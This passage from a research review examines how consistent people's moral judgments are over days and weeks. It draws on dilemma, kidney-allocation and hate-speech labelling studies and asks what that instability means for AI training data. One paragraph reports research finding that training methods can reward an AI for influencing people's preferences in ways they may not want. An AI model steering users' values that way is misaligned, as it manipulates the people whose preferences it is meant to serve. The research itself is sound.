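In all six dilemmas, sacrificing one person would let five others live. One is the dilemma about poisonous gas and a switch. In another, a man on a pier can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In the others, someone can push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient for organs, a hostage can save most of his group by cutting one companion's throat, and a mother can smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding everyone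 in a cellar. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither".

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people online, nearly all British, and paid them a dollar per session. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check, which left 288 people to compare across the first two sessions and 241 for the third. The order of the dilemmas varied from person to person but stayed the same for each person every week. Only the characters' names changed between sessions, so a new answer had to come from the person or their circumstances.

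### Half the ratings moved, and one in seven changed sides

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted four kinds of change:

- A *shift* is any change of rating, even from 6 to 7.
- A *reversal* is a shift that crosses the midpoint, such as from 3 to 5.
- An *adoption* is a shift away from the midpoint, by someone who had said "Neither" and now takes a side.
- A *rejection* is a shift onto the midpoint, by someone who gives up a side.

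| Dilemma | Correlation, sessions 1–2 | Shifts | Reversals | Adoptions | Rejections | Reversals, sessions 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 8% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 7% | 6% | 15% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
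| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

About half of the shifts stayed on one side of the scale and would not have changed a yes-or-no label. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale.

People changed their verdicts most on the gas dilemma and least on the transplant, yet the transplant had the second-lowest correlation of the six. This is probably because most people rated the surgeon's act close to 7 both times. When nearly everyone gives the same rating, a few large changes can lower the correlation, and the people who reversed on the transplant moved by 4.6 points on average. A team that ranked these items by correlation would discard the transplant before the baby, although more people reversed on the baby.

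Answers were steadier between the second and third sessions, when the average correlation rose to 0.74. The people who stayed had become more consistent, so the rise was not just the result of erratic people dropping out. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Rehren (2020) looked at the first interval using only the 241 people who finished and found a correlation of 0.67 with 14% reversals, almost the same as for the full group. These people may have started to remember the dilemmas or their own answers by the later sessions.

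In an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) had 122 adults answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation was again 0.66, but the two figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the six results, whereas Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers before correlating them. An average should be more stable than a single answer, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The single answers in the earlier study were therefore probably less consistent than 0.66 suggests, although yes-or-no answers also record less detail than ratings, which can lower a correlation.

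Helzer and colleagues consider their results encouraging. They also had two larger groups make 32 judgments across eight contexts known to sway people, and report that individuals kept their relative standing as more or less utilitarian, with "near-perfect consistency" once the decisions were aggregated. This consistency is reassuring for a psychologist who can average many answers to measure how utilitarian someone is, but much less useful to someone building a moral dataset, who publishes a separate label for every item.

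### What a filter would remove

Reversals, adoptions and rejections don't overlap, so their published rates can be added to estimate what share of judgments increasingly strict filters would have removed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not filter their data this way. The calculation below uses their tables for the first two sessions and counts one person's pair of ratings on one dilemma as one judgment.

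| Drop a judgment if the person... | All six dilemmas | Gas | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversed | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| reversed, or moved to or from "Neither" | 25% | 35% | 12% |
| changed the rating at all | 49% | 56% | 30% |

Half of what the strictest rule removes is movement within one side of the seven-point scale, such as from "definitely should not" to a slightly weaker no. These shifts disappear when answers are reduced to yes, no and undecided, so the middle rule makes more sense for a dataset that will use those labels.

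All three rules also change the mix of cases. The strictest keeps 44 of every 100 judgments about the gas dilemma and 70 of every 100 about the transplant dilemma. Training data filtered this way would contain many more judgments about the transplant than about the gas.

Filtering out people instead of judgments discards far more usable data. Only 46% of participants never reversed a judgment, so keeping only those people removes more than half the sample. About three-quarters of the discarded judgments were not reversals. A rule that allowed no shifts would keep 5% of participants, or about 14 people.

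Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes came from many people who each changed a few answers, which weakens the case for removing people. A simple calculation supports their conclusion. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse a judgment, at the rates in the table, 41% of people would have had no reversals, 40% one, 16% two and 4% three or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%. There were slightly more very steady and very unsteady people than chance would produce, but no distinct group of bad annotators to remove. The attention checks may already have removed such a group.

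### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third session to look for signs that people had changed their verdicts after thinking again.

People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma were more likely than others to reverse it again a week later, with odds about 4.9 times as high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had expected a reasoned change to last another week, and they infer from this result that changes "did not generally persist".

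That goes too far, because reversals were rare to begin with, and odds nearly five times as high can still be low. Combined with the overall reversal rates, the odds ratio implies that roughly a third of those who had reversed switched back. The higher odds ratio in Rehren's thesis, 7.6, would make it about two-fifths. Either way, most of the new verdicts held for another week.

Plenty of them would have held by luck, however. Suppose a person says yes with a fixed probability p. They give different answers in the first two sessions with probability 2p(1 − p). They change and then change back, answering yes-no-yes or no-yes-no, with probability

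p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

This is half of 2p(1 − p) for any p. So people who waver will go back half the time, while people who have settled on a new view will hardly ever do so. The observed figure is between the two, but closer to the rate for wavering.

The size of the shifts supports a similar conclusion. Rehren found that for every point people's judgments moved in one week, they tended to move about 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other. Random error around a fixed opinion would give 0.5, and lasting changes would give 0. By this rough estimate, between a fifth and a third of the changes could have been lasting. Even these may not have come from reasoning, since people who remembered and repeated their second answer would show the same pattern.

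If reconsideration drives the changes, people who are inclined to reconsider should change more often. To test this, the researchers gave participants one questionnaire on willingness to revise beliefs, another on enjoyment of mental effort, and seven puzzles in which the answer that springs to mind is wrong. None of these measures of thinking style predicted shifts. People who enjoyed mental effort reversed slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles reversed slightly less often. The questionnaire on mental effort was unreliable, because its five questions barely correlated with each other.

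Finally, when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants directly, nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. Those 16% accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions, and even that overstates the share due to reconsideration, because it includes their reversals on dilemmas they had not reconsidered.

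The 16% of people who said they had changed their minds made 17% of the shifts, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Some of them had not changed any rating at all. The self-reports are therefore hard to rely on as evidence for or against reasoned change.

Rehren concedes that this kind of evidence could have supported the idea that people change their verdicts for reasons, but cannot rule it out. Someone might have reconsidered a verdict in the first week and again in the second. In a better experiment, researchers would give people arguments against some of their verdicts between sessions, then check whether those verdicts changed more than the rest.

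Another explanation is that people felt more certain the second time and gave stronger ratings. This can't account for reversals, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign of it in the other changes. When a rating moved but stayed on the same side of the scale, it became more extreme only 45% of the time.

### Wavering or bad measurement

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that people's real moral judgments are steady but the survey records them badly. They also note a common complaint that participants don't take such outlandish stories seriously.

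Inattention and confusion about the scale could plausibly explain some of the changed answers. The attention check was a passage that read like another dilemma but ended with an instruction to select a particular answer. Of the 356 people who returned for the second session, 68 failed it, apparently after passing a week earlier. If attention varies that much, some of the people who passed must have skimmed other dilemmas. The scale could also confuse people because its low end meant that the agent should act, so anyone who forgot this would record a firm no as a firm yes.

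That kind of slip would explain the transplant results rather well, since it is hard to believe that many people who firmly oppose killing a patient for organs change their minds within a week. If all the transplant reversals were slips, and slips were equally common in the other dilemmas, they would account for 8 of the 14 percentage points in the average reversal rate. They would still leave 12 of the gas dilemma's 20 points, which look like real indecision about a hard case. Slips explain less if some people truly wavered about the surgeon too.

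Circumstances could also have changed people's judgments from one week to the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin near the computer, but they tested none of these and cite conflicting studies on all three.

The reason an answer changed matters less for a moral dataset than for a theory of moral judgment, because a label that records a slip is as misleading as one that records a passing mood. The reason does affect the remedy, since a clearer scale would prevent slips but wouldn't help anyone decide what they think about the gas.

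The overall correlation of 0.66 is below the conventional threshold of 0.70, though its margin of error includes 0.70. The correlations for the shark, gas and transplant dilemmas are clearly too low. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object particularly to studies that use a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian, because about one person in seven would get a different result a week later. Rehren also quotes the philosopher Demaree-Cotton, who might be happy to accept that her moral judgments are wrong 20% of the time, and replies that we would not accept this in science, where less is often at stake.

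A reversal rate can overstate the share of unrepresentative labels, because each reversal involves two answers and only one of them needs to be unusual for that person. If everyone wavered equally, a 14% reversal rate would mean that about 8% of single answers differed from what the person would usually say. If instead 28% of judgments were coin flips and the rest were fixed, that share would be 14%. A dataset that asked each person once would therefore contain roughly one unrepresentative verdict in every seven to thirteen, and would not show which ones they were.

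### Moral questionnaires, asked again

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be difficult, and Rehren expected people to be less consistent about them than about ordinary moral statements. The thesis tests this by comparing the dilemmas with two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and returning favours.

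| What people judged | People | Time between sessions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Moral Foundations, students | 123 | 37 days on average | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, adults | 137 | One month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, long-term panel | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, same panel | 127 | One further year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
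| Morality-as-Cooperation, adults | 137 | One month | 0.66 to 0.87 |

Verdicts on the dilemmas are about as stable as results from older interviews and questionnaires that measure moral reasoning, for which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite figures from 0.44 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires' one-month figures are for scores that combine several statements, which should be steadier than a verdict on one dilemma. Allowing for that makes the dilemma verdicts look more stable by comparison, especially next to the 0.46 for fairness among the 137 adults.

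The reversal rates are also close. On the Moral Foundations statements, 13% to 20% of the panel's answers changed sides over two and a half years, compared with 14% for the dilemmas over a week. But Rehren split the questionnaire's scale in two without a midpoint, so a one-point move could count as a reversal, while a reversal on the dilemmas took at least two points. The panel's opinions were therefore probably firmer than the similar rates suggest.

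Even so, people's judgments changed little more over years than over days. If moral views drifted steadily, the long gaps should have produced far more reversals. *Moralized Rationality*, a study of how strongly people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral duty, found the same pattern over shorter periods, with a test-retest correlation of 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four. A dataset builder who repeats some questions after a week may therefore catch most of the inconsistency that a much longer wait would reveal. This may not apply to every task, since consistency fell with time in the two language-annotation papers that varied the interval.

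Poor questions can also produce a low retest figure. The political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues surveyed Australian twins twice, about two years apart. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*, Smith says they "just didn't find much evidence of heritability or stability" in moral foundations. According to a reply on the website of The Righteous Mind, a book that popularised moral foundations theory, the first survey used an improvised, very short set of questions and the second used a better one. If the first set measured almost nothing, comparing it with the second cannot show whether anyone's morals changed. The objection is strong, and it applies to any retest that changes the questions between sessions.

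People may also be more consistent about questions they regard as moral. In the five studies in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) measured attitudes to 19 topics and asked people how far each attitude reflected their core moral beliefs. They measured the attitudes again between two days and two months later. In a study of students' attitudes to alcohol, a one-point difference in the first answer went with a difference of 0.83 points two months later among those who saw their attitude as strongly moral, compared with 0.67 points among those who saw it as less moral. The link between moral conviction and consistency became too weak to be sure of in that study after adjusting for factors such as certainty and importance, but it survived similar adjustments in the other four.

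These were general attitudes rather than verdicts on particular cases, and the strength of the effect varied by topic. If the effect carries over to moral datasets, a stability filter would favour annotators who see a question as a matter of moral conviction over those who see it as a matter of taste or practicality. On a subject like alcohol, the two groups may well give different answers, and the filter would then skew the dataset towards the first group's answers.

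## Kidney-allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Psychologists use dilemmas like the gas leak and the footbridge to study how people judge, while AI developers more often collect a long series of choices between two options and train a model to predict the next one. Two studies added repeats to this second kind of data by asking people, over several sessions, which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Boerstler and colleagues ran two small experiments with up to ten sessions each, and Keswani and colleagues followed with a larger one of up to five. Five researchers worked on both studies, including Sinnott-Armstrong from the dilemma study, so the larger study is not an independent replication.

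### One pair of patients, up to twenty times

Participants in Study Two, the larger of Boerstler's experiments, met this pair:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Hours able to work each week afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A would gain more years and has more relatives to look after. Patient B has waited longer and could work more. The participant had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window or go back. The survey showed the pair again later in the session and twice in every other session, up to 20 times over two weeks. Each time, it randomly placed the patients left or right and shuffled the five rows. A participant who always chose the patient with 25 years to gain counted as perfectly stable, whichever side that patient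 was on.

Participants used the back button in fewer than 2% of trials for each repeated pair. Accidental clicks are therefore a weaker explanation for changed answers here than in the dilemma study, which had no such button.

| | Boerstler, Study One | Boerstler, Study Two | Keswani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about each patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Comparisons per session | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Repeated comparisons | 6, once a session | 6, twice a session | 6, twice a session |
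| Attention checks per session | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | Up to 5, about 45 hours apart |
| People recruited | 30 | 82 | 1,410 |
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |

Boerstler and colleagues analysed only people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested, and discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check. In these checks, a transplant would have shortened one patient's life, so attentive participants should not have chosen that patient. In Keswani and colleagues' checks, one patient would gain no years and was certain to reject the kidney. Of their 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed, but only 404 of those completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. As in any repeated survey, this drop-out may make people look steadier than they were. Both teams also excluded answers with extreme response times.

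### How often people kept to the same patient

Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six repeated comparisons in each experiment to be uncontroversial and three to divide people.

| Comparison | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three uncontroversial | 99% | 99% |
| Study One, meant to be controversial | 92% | 95.3% |
| Study One, meant to be controversial | 92% | 93.9% |
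| Study One, controversial | 59% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three uncontroversial | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Study Two, controversial (the pair above) | 63% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, controversial | 53% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, controversial | 72% | 87.9% |

In their abstract, Boerstler and colleagues say that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons around 10% to 18% of the time, but their tables don't support that range. Instability (100% minus stability) runs from 5% to 10% in Study One and from 12% to 14% in Study Two. The low figures in Study One come from two comparisons that turned out not to be controversial, since 92% of answers favoured the same patient. The safest summary is that people departed from their usual choice about one time in eight on comparisons that divided the group, and about one time in a hundred on easy ones.

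These figures sound better than the 14% of judgments that people reversed in the dilemma study, but comparing them fairly means converting stability into a reversal rate. If m is a group's average stability on a comparison and s is its standard deviation across people, the chance that two answers from the same person differ is roughly

2 × (m − m² − s²)

For the pair in the table, m is 0.858 and s is 0.141, so the chance is about 20%. For the other two controversial comparisons, it is 19% and 17%. Close kidney choices are therefore about as unstable as the gas dilemma, the least stable of the six, although people judging the gas dilemma could also answer "Neither".

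The averages also hide large differences between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six comparisons, but between 15 and 23 were perfectly stable on any given controversial one. Another eight or nine scored below 70%. Someone who flipped a coin 20 times would score below 70% nearly nine times out of ten, so these answers contain little sign of a preference. (The published counts add up to 55 people for each comparison, three more than the stated sample, so they are approximate.)

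An agreement filter would have deleted the comparison on which answers split 53% to 47%, because two randomly chosen people would agree on it only half the time. But the same person asked twice would give the same answer about 81% of the time. Most of the split therefore comes from people with fairly settled and opposite views, which asking each person once could not have shown.

Keswani and colleagues found similar instability in their much larger sample, averaging from 6% to 20% depending on the comparison. They designed the pairs to vary in difficulty, from the easiest, where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four facts favoured each.

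### Close calls take longer and change more

Deleting fast answers would not have raised stability in Study Two. Average stability was 93.1% across all answers to repeated comparisons and 92.1% across those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, between 11.4 and 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds when they stuck to it. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability among people who took longer. In Study One, with only 19 people, there was no clear link between response time and stability.

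Having too many facts to compare does not explain the changes either. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, the patients differed on all five facts, as in the pair above, but four of the differences favoured the same patient, and stability was 99%.

What did predict instability was how evenly the facts balanced for the person choosing. Boerstler and colleagues measured this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse choices between pairs. The model assumes that a person gives each fact a weight, adds up each patient's score, and is more likely to choose the patient with the higher total:

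ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ βf (Af − Bf)

Here Af and Bf are the two patients' values on fact f, such as years waited, and βf is the person's weight for that fact. A computer estimates the weights from the person's choices. With some invented weights, the pair above works out like this:

| Fact | Weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 | +5 | +0.5 |
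| Elderly dependents | 0.50 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Years waiting | 0.30 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Weekly work hours | 0.02 | −20 | −0.4 |
| Obesity level | −0.30 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

A difference of 0.3 means this person would choose Patient A about 57% of the time. For the uncontroversial pair with five differences, the same weights give a total of 3.2 and a probability of 96%. The same person, with fixed priorities, would therefore look unreliable on one pair and very reliable on the other.

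On the controversial comparisons in Study Two, real participants' choices tended to be more stable when the score difference was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same link, using the negative of the score difference as their measure of difficulty.

Erratic answers distort this measure by pushing all of a person's estimated weights towards zero, which makes every comparison look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but they estimated the weights partly from the repeated comparisons whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues used only comparisons that did not repeat, but they do not report any rescaling. Since each study guards against a problem in the other and both found a link between close calls and unstable answers, the link is probably real.

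It also fits what psychologists know about ordinary choices. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, explain that people choose more slowly and less predictably between options they value about equally, and that choosing can itself change a preference. Someone who liked an orange and a chocolate bar equally, then picked the orange, may rate the orange higher afterwards. If people do the same with patients, an arbitrary first choice could make later choices more consistent, and repeating the question would understate how arbitrary the first choice was.

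People who waver on close calls may be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients equally deserving can choose either one without changing their principles. However, *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives a reason not to treat indecision as random choice. In that study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 kidney comparisons, while another 62 could also say "flip a coin". If undecided people choose at random when forced, splitting each coin-flip vote equally between the patients should reproduce the forced group's results. It did not, so a forced choice from an undecided person may still partly reflect which way they lean.

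### Fitting a model to each session

Six repeated comparisons give limited information about how someone decides, so both teams also used the other comparisons, which differed from session to session. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice.

In Study Two, models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. But the models of different people used data from all their sessions, while each session model had at most 60 answers to learn from, and models with less data make more mistakes. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed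 a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 88.6% of the time. Real people therefore fell about 9 percentage points short of what perfect consistency would have produced, rather than the 20 points that separate them from 100% agreement.

Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance by calculating *model stability*, a version of Cohen's kappa that measures agreement between the choices two session models predict on 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

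They then divided participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability, which produced four groups:

| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | They relied on few facts from the start, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | They relied on more facts at first, then narrowed in the same way |
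| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | They relied on many facts throughout and changed little |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | They relied on the most facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

The researchers see three mechanisms of change here: concentrating on the most important fact, weighing many facts in much the same way each time but answering inconsistently, and reshuffling priorities. To measure how widely someone spreads their attention, they calculated the entropy of the weights,

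entropy = −Σ wf ln wf

where wf is each fact's share of the total importance. The result is 0 if one fact decides everything, 0.69 if two count equally, and 2.08 if all eight do.

Noise is unlikely to explain the narrowing in the two groups with stable answers, because random answers would not make people's models steadily simpler. The reshuffling is less certain. The researchers measured it with a running total of squared changes in the weights. That total can only rise, so the total's correlation of 0.74 with session number in the least stable group partly reflects the method. Erratic answers would also change the weights from session to session even if a person's priorities stayed the same, and would spread importance over facts that the person ignores. Keswani and colleagues accept that people in the least stable group may answer more randomly, and found that they decided faster than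 the group with unstable answers and stable models.

The repeated comparisons are a better way to distinguish wavering from change. In Study Two and the larger study, people saw each repeated pair twice in one sitting and again on other days. If they contradicted themselves as often within a sitting as between days, the cause is probably wavering. More contradictions between days than within a sitting would suggest that their mood or views had changed. Neither team reports the two rates separately, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so others could calculate the rates from it.

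### What unstable answers do to a model's predictions

Keswani and colleagues tested whether people with less stable answers are harder to predict. With one method, they trained a small neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The network scores each patient and predicts that the participant will choose the one with the higher score. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

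They also trained a single copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on half of everyone's answers. With this shared model, the gap between the same two groups was only 0.05. But it made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups, so the smaller gap does not mean that it coped better with instability. It probably made more errors because it had to learn what people in general would choose. A shared model has difficulty predicting someone with firm but unusual priorities, whom a personal model can predict easily. That would also explain why the shared model did slightly worse on the most stable group than on the two middle groups.

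Some of the 16-point gap would remain even if a model learned every participant's usual choices perfectly. If a participant makes their usual choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will still be wrong on 20% of their test answers. Removing participants who answer inconsistently would therefore lower the reported error rate without making the model represent anyone's values more accurately. These data would allow a fairer test that compares the predictions with each person's most frequent answer to the repeated comparisons.

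The researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly with time in three of four tests, but the rise was small. The error rate started at roughly 20% to 27%, and the regressions imply that it grew by less than two percentage points each time the number of questions since training doubled. Most of this group's unpredictability was present from the start, which again looks more like wavering than a steady change of view.

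Both teams filtered for attention, response time and the number of answers or sessions completed, but neither removed answers, comparisons or people for being unstable. They studied the contradictions instead. There is good reason to keep these in training data too because, as Boerstler and colleagues explain, difficult comparisons reveal the most about where a person switches from choosing one patient to choosing the other. A filter that removed unstable comparisons would leave mainly those on which almost any sensible set of weights gives the same answer.

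Active learning methods choose each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, which often means asking people to compare closely matched options. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. One version still outperformed random questions when answers varied only because the options were close. It lost that advantage when people's underlying weights varied a lot from one answer to the next, or when people changed their views drastically and had many facts to weigh. A developer would need to repeat some questions to know which kind of instability was present.

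### Which answer should an AI follow?

Suppose a participant chooses Patient A in the first week and Patient B in the second. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI meant to reflect this person's values should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. They argue that the AI should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection or experience with the task, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention.

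The study's results show how hard the distinction is to apply. For participants who came to rely on fewer facts, the later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered, but the earlier ones are better if they were getting tired. Participants who weighed many facts throughout may not have formed a view yet, and if so, researchers should keep asking until they do. Or they may think a decision about someone's life deserves that much thought, in which case the AI could use their current answers and show them the contradictions.

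Interviews show more clearly what legitimate change looks like. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their kidney choices aloud. While explaining, four changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then realised that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life after the transplant. In a survey, that change would look the same as a careless answer.

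Other interviewees said they needed more information and might decide differently if they had it. Two thought that a patient's children should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. A participant who pictures toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday could choose differently each time without changing their principles. That inconsistency would come from the question's missing detail, and adding the children's ages would fix it better than deleting the answers.

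Asking people for their reasons also has limits. In the larger study, people who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. In the two groups with the most stable answers, these ratings differed most from the weights inferred from people's choices, although the evidence for a difference between groups was borderline. People in these two groups seem to have relied on a few facts while believing they had considered more.

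Keswani and colleagues describe existing techniques that give more weight to recent answers, which suit people who have reconsidered, and others that tolerate random errors, which suit people who waver. They did not test either kind on their data. The wrong technique could do harm, because giving more weight to a tired participant's latest answers would teach the AI to copy that participant's shortcuts.

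Pooling many people's answers smooths out individual wavering but creates a problem for models trained to match the spread of those answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models 14 kidney comparisons, repeating each one 60 times. People had chosen the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. The researchers want models to reflect the human spread. But a single round of answers includes both lasting disagreement between people and wavering by individuals, and a model trained to match the combined spread would reproduce both. It might then answer randomly on a question where most people hold firm, opposing views.

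Knowing why someone changed their answer would not always settle which answer to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning, which leaves a person better informed, from changes in values that make them neither better informed nor more rational. When values change in this second way, the later preference has no more authority than the earlier one. An AI can also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

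Dataset builders have the smaller problem of not deleting answers from people who have reconsidered. Response stability is poorly suited to this because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses Patient A in the first ten showings and Patient B in the next ten scores 50%, the lowest possible score, and so does someone who alternates every time. The first pattern suggests a lasting change of mind, while the second suggests no settled view. A researcher with 20 answers per person could easily tell the two apart, but with the usual single repeat both people could look the same.

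## Hateful and offensive text labelled again after two weeks

Companies that moderate websites or build chatbots collect comments that people have labelled as hateful or offensive. These labels usually involve a moral judgment. Hateful speech is typically defined as speech that threatens or demeans people because of their identity. To decide whether a joke about immigrants demeans them, an annotator needs some view of how immigrants ought to be treated.

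In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue that labelling offensiveness is essentially moral judgment. Each of their 4,309 participants, from 21 countries, rated about 35 social media comments on a five-point scale and then filled in a Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, the concern about harming others, gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The difference for purity was 0.05 points. Moral concerns therefore affect these labels, but they predict only a little of how any one person will rate a comment.

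Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021) argue in *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* that hateful acts often stem from moral values. The ratings are better evidence here because they come from the labellers.

Davani and colleagues also found that differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. But everyone gave their ratings in one session. Without a second session, someone who is always strict looks the same as someone who happened to be strict that day.

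### Ninety-six comments in two languages

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, ran such a second session. They recruited native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 comments from the Fox News website, on subjects such as the Black Lives Matter protests, as hateful or not hateful. The annotators saw half the comments in English and half in German. They were given only a one-sentence definition and two examples, so they had to rely largely on their own judgment.

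Participants labelled all 96 items again two to eight weeks later, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The researchers also shuffled the two answer options. Of the 30 people recruited, 28 came back and 22 passed every attention check.

A translation is like an extreme paraphrase because every word changes but the meaning should stay the same. Here, expert German speakers had corrected machine translations, aiming to keep the level and nuance of the abuse.

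| Comparison | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, all comments | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Same annotator, same language both times | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| Same annotator, language switched | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| Two different annotators | 64.2% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote, first session and second | 88.4% | 0.77 |
| Majority vote and the dataset's original labels | 71.7% | 0.44 |

Switching languages did not lower agreement, though the researchers had expected it to because bilingual people feel swear words less strongly in their second language and judge some moral dilemmas differently in it. The weaker response to swear words may have mattered little because only about one comment in eight contained an offensive term. The effect on dilemmas is also narrower than it first appeared. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled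 46 samples and found a small effect for dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone must harm another person directly, but none for stories about everyday conduct. Labelling comments is closer to judging everyday conduct. Fluency may matter too. According to *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, the effect in dilemmas of direct harm is consistent among people with intermediate skill in the second language but not among highly proficient ones.

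The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Suppose that translation reverses a share f of labels, on top of the usual wavering. If annotators match themselves at a rate a without translation, then

fall in agreement = f × (2a − 1)

With same-language agreement at 72.3%, a translation that reversed one label in twenty would lower agreement by only about two points. The two halves of the experiment differed by nearly five points in the direction nobody had predicted, so a two-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed. Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that 96 comments were too few to isolate the effect of language. The firmer result is that people changed their labels on more than a quarter of the comments they saw in the same language both times, and rewording can't explain those changes.

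### One erratic annotator and a steadier crowd

Individual annotators matched their own earlier labels on 20.0% to 91.6% of comments. The lowest score is far below what guessing would produce, which a change of standard could explain. An annotator who called nearly everything hateful in one session and only the most blatant comments hateful in the other would constantly contradict themselves but still pass the attention checks, which were clear examples of hateful language. Without the lowest-scoring annotator, the average would rise from 74.5% to about 77%.

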